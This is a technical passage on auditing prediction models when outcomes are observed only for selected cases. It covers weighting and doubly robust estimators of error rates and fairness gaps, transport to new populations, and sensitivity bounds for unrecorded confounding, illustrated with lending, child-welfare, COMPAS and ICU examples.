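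### The loss takes the place of the outcome

Let f(X) be the model's prediction, Y the outcome and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is. L could be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, or the distance between f(X) and Y. The auditor takes the model as given, so L depends only on X and Y. If selection is independent of Y among units with the same covariates, it is also independent of L, and

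E[TL/π(X)] = E[L].

The lender was already using this formula to estimate how often its model was wrong. Here the outcome model in AIPW predicts the loss instead of the outcome, but the bias formulas are the same.

The propensity model should include every covariate the judge, lender or doctor relied on, even those the audited model does not use. The auditor also needs data that the audited model was not trained on, since a model usually does better on its own training data.

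### Error rates are ratios

Suppose the lender's model flags some applicants as likely to default. Write Ŷ = 1 for a flagged applicant and Y = 1 for one who would default. The false-positive rate is the share flagged among applicants who would repay, and its weighted estimate is

Σ [T/π̂(X)] (1 − Y)Ŷ / Σ [T/π̂(X)] (1 − Y).

The denominator estimates how many applicants would repay, which the lender cannot count because it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. The estimate is therefore always a ratio of two weighted sums, like Hájek's estimator. Its bias in large samples is

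Cov(r(X), Ŷ | Y = 0) / E[r(X) | Y = 0],

which is the Hájek bias among applicants who would repay. If every fitted propensity in a group is wrong by the same factor, r(X) is constant and the bias is zero.

Some error rates can be estimated without normalising the weights. The lender may also want to know what share of flagged applicants would default. It knows how many applicants the model flagged, so it could divide the weighted number of defaults by that count. But if the fitted propensities were half as large as they should be, the estimate would double. Dividing by the weighted number of flagged, approved applicants removes this error.

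### How wrong weights can create a disparity

Suppose the lender has branches in two towns, North and South, each with 500 applicants of type A and 500 of type B. In each town, 400 applicants of each type would repay. Among those who would repay, the model flags 40 of the 400 type A applicants and 120 of the 400 type B applicants, so the true false-positive rate in each town is 160/800 = 0.20.

The North branch approves type A with probability 0.8 and type B with probability 0.2. An auditor fits the propensity model to North's records and uses it for both towns. The table shows what happens under two possible policies in South.

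| | North | South, half as many approvals | South, few type B approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| True propensity, A and B | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.05 |
| Propensity used, A and B | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| False-positive rate, unweighted | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.112 |
| False-positive rate, weighted | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| True false-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If South approves half as many applicants of each type, its weights are all half as large as they should be, but the error cancels. If South approves fewer applicants of type B only, the weighted audit shows a gap of 6 percentage points between the towns, although the model treats them identically. Without weights, the gap is 2.8 points. Weighting improves both estimates, but it corrects North's completely and South's only partly, so the comparison gets worse.

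The auditor could have found the error by adding up the weights for each type within each town. South approved 25 applicants of type B, and at a weight of 5 each they represent 125 people, but the town has 500 on file. Adding the weights across both towns would make the error less obvious.

A separate propensity model for South would remove the bias, but only 20 of its approved type B applicants would repay. Each would have a weight of 20, and the estimate for South would have a standard deviation of about 0.05, nearly as large as the false gap. An audit therefore needs more data on smaller groups to detect moderate disparities, even if the propensity model is right.

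### Error rates for a decision that was not taken

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, applied doubly robust estimation to error rates. Their data were more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with over 1,000 features per call. They wanted to predict Y, whether someone would report the family again within six months if the agency did not investigate. Let T = 1 for a call that the agency did not investigate.

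Their method replaces the partly unknown Y with the AIPW value for each call,

φ = m̂(X) + [T/π̂(X)] (Y − m̂(X)),

and estimates the false-positive rate as

Σ Ŷ(1 − φ) / Σ (1 − φ).

This estimate is doubly robust, but it loses two advantages of the plain weighted ratio. A scale error in the weights no longer cancels, because the weights apply only to the correction. The estimate can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, a call with m̂(X) = 0.2, π̂(X) = 0.1 and Y = 1 has a φ of 8.2, so it enters both sums as a negative number.

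Coston and colleagues compared two random-forest models, the first trained on the observed outcomes of all calls and the second only on calls that the agency had not investigated. The first model looked better when judged by observed outcomes, and the two looked about equal when judged only on calls without an investigation. In the doubly robust audit, the second model ranked families by risk more accurately and gave better calibrated probabilities, while the first underestimated risk. The first model had learned to predict low risk for some families who were unlikely to be reported again because the agency had intervened.

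The audit was not entirely neutral between the two models, because it used the second model's predictions as m̂(X). If the weights were too small, φ would stay close to those predictions and the second model would look well calibrated whether or not it was. Coston and colleagues separately checked how well each model identified the children whom the agency later placed outside the home. The first model had a 0.48 chance of ranking a case that led to placement above one that did not, slightly worse than guessing, and the second had a 0.62 chance. If each model flagged half the calls, about the share the agency investigated, the first would miss nearly half of the later placements and the second would miss 27%. These results support the audit's conclusion, provided that the agency's placements reflect real risk.

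### Equalising the wrong error rates

Coston and colleagues showed that trying to remove a disparity can backfire if auditors measure it using observed outcomes. They simulated 100,000 people in two groups with the same risk of a bad outcome without treatment. Treatment cut the risk by 90% in both groups, but 71% of one group received it and only 40% of the other.

They then adjusted a model's scores with a standard method that equalises error rates for the observed outcomes. The table shows the average score among people who did not have a bad outcome (false positives) and 1 minus the average score among people who did (false negatives).

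| Group | Adjustment | False negatives, observed | False negatives, without treatment | False positives, observed | False positives, without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated more often | Before | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Treated less often | Before | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Treated more often | After | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Treated less often | After | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

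The adjustment closed a two-point gap in the observed false-negative rate but created a six-point gap in the rate that matters for deciding whom to treat. The group that was already treated less often fared worse on both measures. Both the propensity and outcome models were correctly specified in this simulation, so the harm came from equalising the wrong rate.

Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, explain the mechanism with the example of a school that assigns tutors. In the past, 60% of minority students who needed a tutor got one, compared with 40% of majority students. Suppose tutoring always works, and a model flags 80% of the students who failed and 10% of those who passed, in both groups. Its error rates on observed outcomes are then equal across the groups. But 60% of the minority students who needed a tutor passed because they had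 one, and the model flags only 10% of them. It flags 80% of the other 40%, so in total it flags 38% of the minority students who need a tutor. The same calculation gives 52% for the majority. If the school then relied on the model alone, the share of minority students in need who get tutors would fall from 60% to 38%.

### Flipping predictions to equalise the right ones

Mishler and colleagues adjust an existing yes-or-no prediction so that both error rates, measured for the outcome without intervention, are nearly equal between two groups. The adjustment changes some predictions at random, with a probability that depends only on the person's group and original prediction. A linear program chooses these four probabilities to minimise the total loss from errors while keeping the gaps between groups below a chosen tolerance. The program uses doubly robust estimates of the error rates.

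They tested the method on public records for 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the commercial tool COMPAS had scored for risk of reoffending. They counted defendants as released if they left jail within three days of arrest. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the estimated error rates changed as follows.

| Error rate if released | COMPAS | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
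| False positives, Black defendants | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| False positives, white defendants | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| False negatives, Black defendants | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| False negatives, white defendants | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The adjustment changed 9% of predictions and raised the overall error rate from 0.36 to 0.39. It narrowed the gap in false positives mainly by labelling more white defendants as high-risk. It changed 23% of white defendants' low-risk labels and 9% of Black defendants' high-risk labels. Mishler and colleagues draw no strong conclusions about COMPAS. Their propensity model had only a few covariates, such as age, gender, charge and prior crimes, and the three-day cutoff was somewhat arbitrary.

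A wrong propensity model is more dangerous here than in an audit, because the method uses the estimates to change decisions. In the two-town example, the auditor estimated false-positive rates of 0.20 in North and 0.14 in South. Clearing 30% of the flagged applicants in North would make the estimates equal, but the true rates would be 0.14 in North and 0.20 in South.

Mishler and colleagues also applied the method to the Allegheny County data. They first removed the calls whose estimated chance of an investigation was above 0.99, about 20% of the total, although keeping them made little difference. The original predictions were already nearly fair, so the adjustment hardly changed them when the two kinds of error were given similar weight. When missing a risky family was given more than twice the weight of a false alarm, the method flagged every call, which satisfies the fairness condition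 perfectly but makes the predictions useless.

### Comparing models that are equally accurate

A regulator may ask whether a lender could have used a fairer model without losing accuracy. In US law, a company can defend a practice that disadvantages a protected group as a "business necessity", but a fairer model that is equally accurate would weaken that defence. To answer the regulator's question, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, developed an algorithm that finds the smallest and largest disparity among all models of a given type whose average loss is below a limit.

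One approach to selective labels uses prediction instead of weighting. An outcome model fitted to approved applicants estimates every applicant's default risk, and these estimates replace either the missing outcomes or all outcomes. This avoids large weights but gives up double robustness. Its theoretical guarantee assumes the outcome model is exactly right.

They tested the method on 7,414 personal-loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, of which the bank funded 44.9%. To have an outcome for every applicant, they simulated funding decisions and defaults from models fitted to the real ones. They compared applicants from disadvantaged regions with the rest. Evaluating only funded applicants understated the disparities of every model tested and overstated the accuracy of models trained on funded applicants alone. Using predicted outcomes, the algorithm found models with smaller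 disparities than the benchmarks and about the same accuracy.

They also audited COMPAS against simple models that use only age and number of prior offences. Among models with a loss within 1% of COMPAS's, the difference between the average scores of Black and white defendants ranged from −0.060 to 0.120, compared with 0.194 for COMPAS. They did not correct for selection because their data set has no information on defendants who stayed in jail. The result therefore describes released defendants and could differ for everyone who was arrested.

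### Auditing a model for a new population

A hospital that is considering a model developed elsewhere has two problems. The patients with known outcomes do not represent the original hospital, and the original hospital does not represent the new one. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both. Call the original population the source and the new one the target. Their formula for the average loss in the target is

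E_target[L] = E_source[ (p_target(X)/p_source(X)) × (T/π(X)) × L ],

where p_target(X) and p_source(X) describe how common each kind of unit is in the two populations. The first weight turns source patients into target patients, and the second turns labelled source patients into all source patients.

Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants, half of each type, plans to use its model in a city where 10% of applicants are type A and 90% are type B. The model's true error rate there is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.28.

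| Type | Approved | Wrong predictions | Population weight | Selection weight | Combined weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 40 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 30 | 1.8 | 5 | 9 | 270 |

The weighted errors add up to 280, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.28. Correcting only for selection gives 0.20, and correcting only for the change of population, with normalised weights, gives 0.238. The combined weights are more uneven than either set alone, and the effective sample size falls from 320 with the selection weights to 123. Errors in the weights also multiply, so if both weights for type B were twice their correct values, the combined weight would be four times its correct value.

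The formula requires two assumptions beyond the usual ones. Units with the same covariates must have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations, and the target must not contain kinds of units that are absent or extremely rare in the source. The auditor lacks the outcomes needed to check the first assumption.

Ulichney and Coston do not rely on the weights alone. Let ĝ(X) be the estimated chance that a unit in the combined data comes from the target, and let m̂(X) now predict the loss. Their estimator is

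(1/n_target) { Σ_target m̂(X) + Σ_source [ĝ(X)/(1 − ĝ(X))] [T/π̂(X)] (L − m̂(X)) }.

The estimator averages the predicted loss over the target population and adds a weighted correction from labelled source units. It is consistent if either the loss model or both weight models are correct. The usual confidence interval is valid if the errors of all three models shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

### Tests on hospital records

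Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator with eICU, a database of over 200,000 US intensive-care admissions. They trained a model on 1,095 patients from one hospital, used another 730 from the same hospital for the audit, and estimated the model's average absolute error at three other hospitals. The patients' characteristics were real, but the outcomes and labels were simulated so the true error was known. About 30% of patients at the first hospital had labels. Stronger selection made older patients, who had the highest risk, less likely to have labels.

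The combined estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. The other comparisons were less clear.

| Target hospital | Patients | Difference from the source | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 443 | 1,829 | Younger, more Black patients | Correcting only for population did about as well |
| 199 | 2,120 | More white patients | Correcting only for selection did about as well |
| 283 | 1,049 | Older, more patients of other or unknown ethnicity | Too uncertain to rank the methods |

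With only 20 simulations for each strength of selection, small differences could be due to chance. The two simpler methods were doubly robust estimators, one correcting only for selection (the 2020 method of Coston and colleagues) and the other only for the difference in population. The population-only method compared the target with all source patients, labelled or not, so its correction was too small by a factor of about three. Comparing the target directly with the labelled patients would have estimated both weights as a single ratio. The experiment therefore shows the error from ignoring selection, but it doesn't show that an auditor needs two separate models.

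Using both weights without a loss model gave clearly biased results in this experiment, but nearly unbiased results when the covariates were simulated too. The difference between real hospitals may not follow the logistic curve that Ulichney and Coston fitted to it. If it does not, this is another case in which an outcome model compensated for a wrong propensity model.

In a second experiment, the outcomes and labels were also real. The model predicted four abnormal laboratory results, including high BNP (a sign of heart strain) and low blood oxygen. Each outcome was known only if a doctor had ordered the test within the first 12 or 24 hours. The combined method estimated a much larger error than the uncorrected average or the selection-only method did for BNP at hospitals 443 and 199, and for low oxygen at hospital 199. Nobody knows the true error for untested patients, so these differences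 do not show which estimate is best. The covariates covered demographics, admission details and type of unit, but a doctor's decision to test probably also depends on symptoms.

Ulichney and Coston then violated one assumption at a time in fully simulated data:

| Violation | Result |
|---|---|
| A hidden factor affects both labels and outcomes | Every method becomes more biased; the two that use both weights do best when the violation is mild or moderate |
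| Outcomes differ between populations for the same covariates | Every method becomes more biased; the two that use both weights do best |
| Part of the source population has no labels | The combined method stays unbiased; the selection-only method becomes biased |
| Part of the target lies where the source has few units | The combined method has the least bias and the lowest RMSE |

The third result is less reassuring than it looks because the units without labels were in the lower tail of the source population, while the target in these simulations was generally shifted upwards. Probably few target units resembled the unlabelled ones, so the missing outcomes had little effect. The problem would be much harder for a hospital whose patients resemble those whom doctors at the source hospital never tested.

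### Measuring unfairness in the data

The audits so far evaluate a particular model. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, instead ask whether the data would lead any accurate model to treat two groups differently. Let G be a person's group, 0 or 1, and let m(X) be the true probability of a positive outcome given the features. One of their measures is

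E[m(X) | G = 1] − E[m(X) | G = 0].

Suppose type A applicants default 10% of the time and type B applicants 30%, in both groups. If group 1 is 80% type A and group 0 is 20% type A, the average risk is 0.14 in group 1 and 0.26 in group 0, a difference of −0.12. This difference exists before anyone fits a model. It is not the causal effect of group membership, and the formula cannot be used to determine whether it is unjust.

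For group 1, their estimator is

(1/n₁) Σ [ê(X)(Y − m̂(X)) + G m̂(X)],

where n₁ is the size of the group and ê(X) is the estimated probability of belonging to it given the features. The bias is proportional to the average product of the errors in ê(X) and m̂(X), so the estimator is doubly robust. But ê(X) multiplies the prediction errors instead of dividing them, which means that a very small probability cannot produce an enormous weight.

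Rudoler and colleagues mostly add this correction directly, as AIPW does. They use TMLE for a measure of how strongly group and outcome are related after accounting for the features, because that measure cannot be negative and adding the correction directly could produce a negative estimate.

An audit of a fixed model and an audit of the data also have different kinds of uncertainty. A model trained on a small sample may pick up a chance relationship that produces a disparity. A larger evaluation sample narrows the confidence interval around that model's disparity, which makes the interval less likely to contain the true disparity in the population. In simulations with no population disparity, Rudoler and colleagues found that intervals for the fixed model could contain the true value less often as the evaluation sample grew, while the intervals from their own method stayed closer to 95%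 coverage. Their intervals were less reliable when either the group model or the outcome model was wrong, even though the estimate was still consistent.

The table shows two of their measures for standard data sets, with 95% confidence intervals. In the Adult data, the outcome is an income above $50,000 and the comparison is between men and women. In the Law School data, the outcome is passing the bar exam and the comparison is between white and other students.

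| Measure | Data set | Data | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average predicted probability | Adult | 0.180 (0.170 to 0.191) | 0.178 (0.170 to 0.185) |
| Difference in average predicted probability | Law School | 0.192 (0.172 to 0.212) | 0.194 (0.179 to 0.208) |
| Same, among people with a positive outcome | Adult | 0.072 (0.039 to 0.105) | 0.101 (0.074 to 0.129) |
| Same, among people with a positive outcome | Law School | 0.135 (0.120 to 0.150) | 0.127 (0.113 to 0.141) |

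The two kinds of audit nearly agree on the first measure. On the second, the model's disparity in the Adult data is larger than the estimate for the data, but the intervals overlap. When Rudoler and colleagues turned the probabilities into yes-or-no decisions at a cutoff of 0.5, the two audits gave identical estimates and intervals. With a cutoff, the intervals for the data are valid only if few people have probabilities close to it, which they did not check.

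Their method assumes that everyone's outcome is known. A lender that knew outcomes only for approved applicants would have to multiply each prediction error by T/π̂(X), and very small approval propensities could again produce extreme weights.

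## When unrecorded factors drove the selection, 2006–2026

The methods so far rely on recorded covariates, so they cannot remove the bias that arises when a judge or loan officer acted on relevant information missing from the records. In a sensitivity analysis, an auditor can instead assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors influenced the selection and calculate the range of answers that remain possible.

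*Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) gives an example of how badly hidden factors can mislead. A 1990 review of observational studies found strong support for the idea that dietary carotenoids reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene. People who take vitamin supplements tend to be healthier and better off to begin with, and the earlier studies probably did not fully adjust for this.

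### Balanced on type but still biased

In the earlier example, loan officers knew which applicants had steady jobs but did not record it. The lender estimated an error rate of 0.16 instead of 0.20, even though its weighted sample was perfectly balanced on type. Officers approved 36% of type B applicants with steady jobs and 4% of the rest, so 90 of the 100 they approved had steady jobs. The weighted sample therefore contained 450 type B applicants with steady jobs and 50 without, when there were 250 of each.

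An outcome model does not help, because the audited model is wrong about 22% of the approved type B applicants, and an outcome model fitted to them predicts a 22% error rate for all 500. AIPW therefore also gives 0.16. More data or a more flexible learner would only make the lender's estimate of the 0.2 approval rate more precise.

### A limit on the odds

In 2006 Tan proposed the marginal sensitivity model, which limits the effect of hidden factors with a single number, Λ. Let U stand for everything unrecorded that influenced both selection and outcome, and let π(X, U) be the chance of selection given both X and U. The model assumes that

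1/Λ ≤ [π(X, U)/(1 − π(X, U))] / [π(X)/(1 − π(X))] ≤ Λ.

The middle expression is an odds ratio. If Λ = 1, hidden factors make no difference. If Λ = 2, learning U could at most double or halve the odds of selection calculated from X. The model makes no assumption about what U is or how it affects the outcome.

For the lender, type B applicants have approval odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The odds are 0.56 for those with steady jobs and 0.042 for the rest, so Λ would have to be 6 to allow for this. However, Zhao and colleagues define U as the outcome itself, which is enough for estimating a mean. Officers approved 22 of the 150 type B applicants the model was wrong about, at odds of 0.17, and 78 of the other 350, at odds of 0.29, so a Λ of 1.45 is enough under this definition. It is smaller because jobs strongly affect approval but only loosely predict the model's errors.

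### The lender's interval at Λ = 1.5

Under the model, the correct weight for an observed unit is

1 + z(1 − π(X))/π(X),

where z can be anything from 1/Λ to Λ. At Λ = 1.5, the weight for an approved applicant of type A lies between 1.17 and 1.38, and the weight for type B lies between 3.67 and 7. To find the highest possible error rate, the lender gives the largest weights to applicants about whom the model was wrong and the smallest to the others. The 62 errors then have a total weight of 209 and the 438 correct predictions a total weight of 706, so the upper limit is 209/915 = 0.228. Reversing the choice gives a lower limit of 0.109. The interval contains the true rate of 0.20.

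Both limits use normalised weights, which keep every estimate within the range of the observed outcomes. Without normalisation, the upper limit for the share of correct predictions would be 1,041/1,000, or 104%, instead of 89%. Zhao and colleagues point out that normalising is even more important here than in ordinary weighting, because nearly every set of weights they consider is wrong and their sum can be far from n.

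For outcomes that are not just yes or no, the extreme estimates also come from giving the largest weights to outcomes on one side of some cutoff and the smallest to the rest, so a computer can find them by sorting the outcomes and trying each cutoff. To allow for sampling error, Zhao and colleagues repeat the calculation on many bootstrap samples, refitting the propensity model each time. The 2.5th percentile of the lower limits and the 97.5th percentile of the upper limits form a 95% confidence interval. They recommend reporting both this interval and the range of estimates from the original sample.

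An auditor can also choose Λ to cover a misspecified propensity model, by comparing the true odds with the fitted odds. The model's error then uses up part of the allowance for unrecorded factors. If the lender's fitted propensities are 0.7 and 0.3, the error in those values alone requires a Λ of 1.71, and covering the hidden jobs as well requires a Λ of 2.5. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that including both kinds of error makes Λ harder to choose.

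### Sharper bounds

The interval from 0.109 to 0.228 is wider than necessary. At the upper limit, the weights of the approved applicants add up to 475 for type A and 440 for type B, but the lender knows there are 500 applicants of each type. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) shows that the narrowest valid interval comes from requiring the weights to be right, on average, for every type of unit.

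With this requirement, the lender can no longer give every correct prediction the smallest weight. The errors' weights still add up to 209, but the weights for all applicants must add up to 1,000, so the upper limit is 0.209. The table shows both intervals for several values of Λ.

| Λ | Zhao and colleagues | Dorn and Guo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 1.5 | 0.109–0.228 | 0.127–0.209 |
| 2 | 0.082–0.288 | 0.111–0.258 |
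| 4 | 0.041–0.457 | 0.087–0.424 |
| No limit | 0–1 | 0.062–0.562 |

In the last row, the lender assumes nothing about the 500 refused applicants. The model was wrong about 62 of the approved ones, so the total number of errors must be between 62 and 562.

With continuous covariates, there are infinitely many kinds of unit to balance, but Dorn and Guo proved that the weights need to balance only one conditional quantile of the outcome, the one at level Λ/(Λ + 1). For Λ = 1.5, this is the 60th percentile of the outcome among units with the same covariates (the 40th for the lower limit). If the analyst estimates the quantile badly, the interval becomes too wide, not too narrow. This guarantee assumes that the outcome is continuous and that the propensity model estimates π(X) correctly.

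The gain is greatest when the covariates predict the outcome well. For a treatment effect with normally distributed outcomes, hidden factors can move the estimate by at most 0.32 times the standard deviation that remains after accounting for the covariates when Λ = 1.5, and by at most 0.55 times when Λ = 2. If the covariates predicted the outcome perfectly, hidden factors could not move the estimate at all, though the data still could not show whether those factors had affected selection.

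Dorn and Guo's narrower intervals can be slightly too narrow in small samples. In one simulation with 500 units, their 90% confidence intervals using linear quantile estimates covered the full range of possible effects about 85% of the time, while those of Zhao and colleagues always covered it.

### Limits on the missing outcomes instead

Λ can also be read more simply, as a limit on how much outcomes can differ between selected and unselected units with the same covariates. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) notes that this limit follows from the limit on selection odds by Bayes' rule. The model is wrong about 22% of approved type B applicants, so at Λ = 1.5 its error rate among refused type B applicants is between 14.7% and 33%. For type A the range is 6.7% to 15%. The model therefore makes at most 132 errors on refused type B applicants and 15 on refused type A applicants,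 and adding the 62 observed errors gives 209 again.

In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy start from limits on how much outcomes could differ between selected and unselected cases. They argue that it is hard to say how hidden factors affected a judge's past decisions, and harder when several people decided. For example, a loan exists only if the bank offers it and the applicant accepts, and an applicant may decline because another bank made a better offer. It may be easier to judge how much more often applicants without loans would have defaulted than those who took them. The limits can also come from data, such as defaults on other credit products, or from the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges.

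They applied the method to 372,346 personal-loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which became loans. Of these loans, 2.0% defaulted within five months. They assumed that applicants without loans would have been between 1 and Γ times as likely to default as similar borrowers. The table shows how the evaluation of a credit score trained on past loans changes with Γ. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

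| Measure | No hidden factors | With hidden factors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.143 | 0.138–0.182 (Γ = 2) |
| AUC | 0.637 | 0.575–0.705 (Γ = 1.5) |

The score still ranks applicants better than chance at Γ = 1.5. The squared errors are surprisingly large for loans that rarely default, since predicting 2% for every borrower would give an error of about 0.02. They are more useful for showing how the bounds widen than for measuring the score's accuracy.

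Assuming no hidden factors, the mean squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The bounds for the two groups begin to overlap at Γ = 1.69, so hidden factors could explain the disparity only if applicants without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. Under the same assumption of no hidden factors, the AUC was nearly equal for the two groups, at 0.616 and 0.603.

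Hidden factors also affect which applicants a lender would choose. Rambachan and colleagues built a score that predicts the highest default risk possible at Γ = 2. If the bank funded the least risky third of applicants, using this score instead of the ordinary one would change 10.1% of all decisions.

### Using data from before the decisions began

Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, ask whether patients who would die without a treatment receive it at equal rates across racial groups. They bound these rates without any assumption about hidden factors, using death rates among patients with given characteristics from before the treatment existed.

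Suppose 90 of 100 patients in one group would die without treatment, and doctors treat 50 of the 100. At most ten of those 50 would have survived anyway, so doctors treated at least 40 of the 90, or 44%. If 90 of 100 patients in another group would also die without treatment, but doctors treated only 20 of the 100, they treated at most 20 of the 90, or 22%. Among patients who would die without treatment, the treatment rates of the two groups differ by at least 22 percentage points, whatever the doctors knew. The bounds are much less informative when few patients would die.

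The method requires that the risk without treatment stay the same over time for patients with the same covariates. It also requires that the patients at risk in each group have similar characteristics in both periods. For Covid-19, a new variant or a vaccination campaign could violate either assumption.

In a study of the Covid-19 drug Paxlovid, Byun and colleagues obtained narrower bounds by adding a variant of Tan's model. They found that unrecorded factors as strong as important recorded ones could not explain the racial disparity in who received the drug.

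### Fairer models when labels are missing

Unrecorded factors also make it harder to find a fairer model that is just as accurate. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the accuracy-fairness frontier, the set of results where no model can improve accuracy for either group, or fairness, without doing worse on another of these measures. Their October 2026 draft treats selection in two ways.

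In the first, selection can depend on anything, but the outcome must be yes or no. Accuracy means the share of correct predictions, and fairness means that the model selects equal shares of both groups, which does not depend on the missing outcomes. To test a current model, Liu and colleagues assume that it was right about every case without a label. If another model is still more accurate for both groups and no less fair, the other model must be better whatever the missing labels are.

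This test is demanding because the lender approves only 20% of type B applicants. Even if its model were wrong about all of them, changing its predictions for type B would appear to add more errors than it removed. The theory also requires some observed labels of both outcomes for each kind of unit, so it does not cover a lender that refuses everyone beyond a cutoff.

The second approach allows any measure of accuracy and fairness, and estimates the frontier with inverse-propensity weights and cross-fitting. It assumes overlap and no hidden factors, but Liu and colleagues warn that "soft information", such as an interview or an unrecorded history, can be a hidden factor.

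### Priors in place of the worst case

The intervals above allow for the most damaging hidden factor of a given strength, however unlikely it is. In *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors*, Dhawan, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often too pessimistic. They put a probability distribution, called a prior, on the ways an assumption could fail, and calculate how often the conclusion would change. They also calculate a score from 0 to 1 for the average size of the violations that change it, where a value near 1 means that a small violation is enough.

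One test of this approach compared two diabetes drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, using weight-loss reports that language models had extracted from online forums. The worst-case score for hidden confounding was 0.98 or 0.99 for every covariate and pair of covariates examined. The average score was between 0.56 and 0.61, and the conclusion changed in 31% to 42% of draws from the prior.

Dhawan and colleagues could base their priors for the mix of patients and their outcomes on medical databases and earlier studies, but they chose the prior for hidden confounding themselves. They used a bell curve centred on no confounding and cut off at zero, with a standard deviation of 1 or 1.5. They acknowledge that data cannot readily supply this prior, because hidden confounding is unobservable. The method therefore replaces a choice of Λ with a choice of prior. A reader who disagrees with the prior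 can reject the range of 31% to 42%, whereas a worst-case interval holds for every hidden factor within its limit.

### How to justify Λ

The observed data cannot determine Λ, but an auditor can get a benchmark for it by leaving a recorded covariate out of the propensity model and seeing how much the odds change. Without type, the model gives everyone approval odds of 1, while the true odds are 4 for type A and 0.25 for type B. A hidden factor that affected approval as strongly as type would therefore need Λ = 4, for which even the sharp interval runs from 0.087 to 0.424. This choice is cautious, because the interval allows the hidden factor to predict the model's errors perfectly, which type does not. The benchmark is informal, since a hidden factor could be stronger than the recorded ones.

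A single Λ for everyone may be unrealistic. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) notes that strong hidden factors in a small part of the population can make any moderate Λ implausible. If officers refuse every applicant with a court judgment, those applicants' true odds of selection are zero, so no finite Λ is large enough. The paper's version of the model lets some units exceed the limit or have no chance of selection. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) instead limits the share of the population in which hidden factors can operate. If that share is zero, there is no confounding, and if it is 100%, the lender's bounds are 0.062 and 0.562, the same as with no assumption.

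An auditor can also find how strong hidden bias would have to be to change the conclusion. *Simultaneous Inference for False Discovery Proportions under Sensitivity Models for Observational Studies* (2025) calls this strength the "sensitivity value". Cornfield and colleagues made an early calculation of this kind in 1959, after the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested in 1958 that a genetic trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. They calculated that the trait would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the association. Few people found that plausible, so the calculation strengthened the case against smoking.

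*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to fairness rulings. In one test, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.21 at the strongest confounding considered, above the compliance threshold of 0.05. The ruling of non-compliance therefore held at every strength tested, but the test did not establish how strong confounding would have to be to overturn it.

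### When the interval includes zero disparity

Suppose the lender has branches in two towns and approves half the applicants in each, and its records show no relevant differences among them. Its model is wrong about 10% of approved applicants in the first town and 15% in the second. At Λ = 1.5, the error rate among all applicants is between 8.3% and 12.5% in the first town and between 12.5% and 18.8% in the second. The disparity between the towns could therefore be from zero to about 10 percentage points.

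An auditor should not report this as evidence that the model is equally accurate in both towns, because a gap of 10 points is as compatible with the data and the assumed limit as no gap. The auditor can report that the estimated gap is 5 points, that hidden factors with a Λ below 1.5 cannot explain it, and whether stronger hidden factors are plausible. These figures still need confidence intervals, because the approved applicants are a sample.

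The bounds should also be sharp. With the wider intervals of Zhao and colleagues, the two towns' ranges would overlap at a smaller Λ. Dorn and Guo warn that bounds that are not sharp may include zero because of the method rather than because the result is fragile.

For hidden factors to close the gap at Λ = 1.5, the model would have to be wrong 1.5 times as often about refused applicants as about approved ones in the first town, but only two-thirds as often in the second. If loan officers in both towns use similar information in similar ways, the two ratios are likely to be similar, and the gap remains whatever that shared ratio is. An auditor who can defend that assumption has a much stronger case for a gap than the separate intervals suggest.

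With more records of the same kind, the lender could estimate the ends of the interval more precisely, but they would not move closer together. It could narrow the interval with outcomes for people it would normally refuse. If it approved a random sample of them, as Monedo did, it could measure how often its model was wrong about them instead of assuming a limit.
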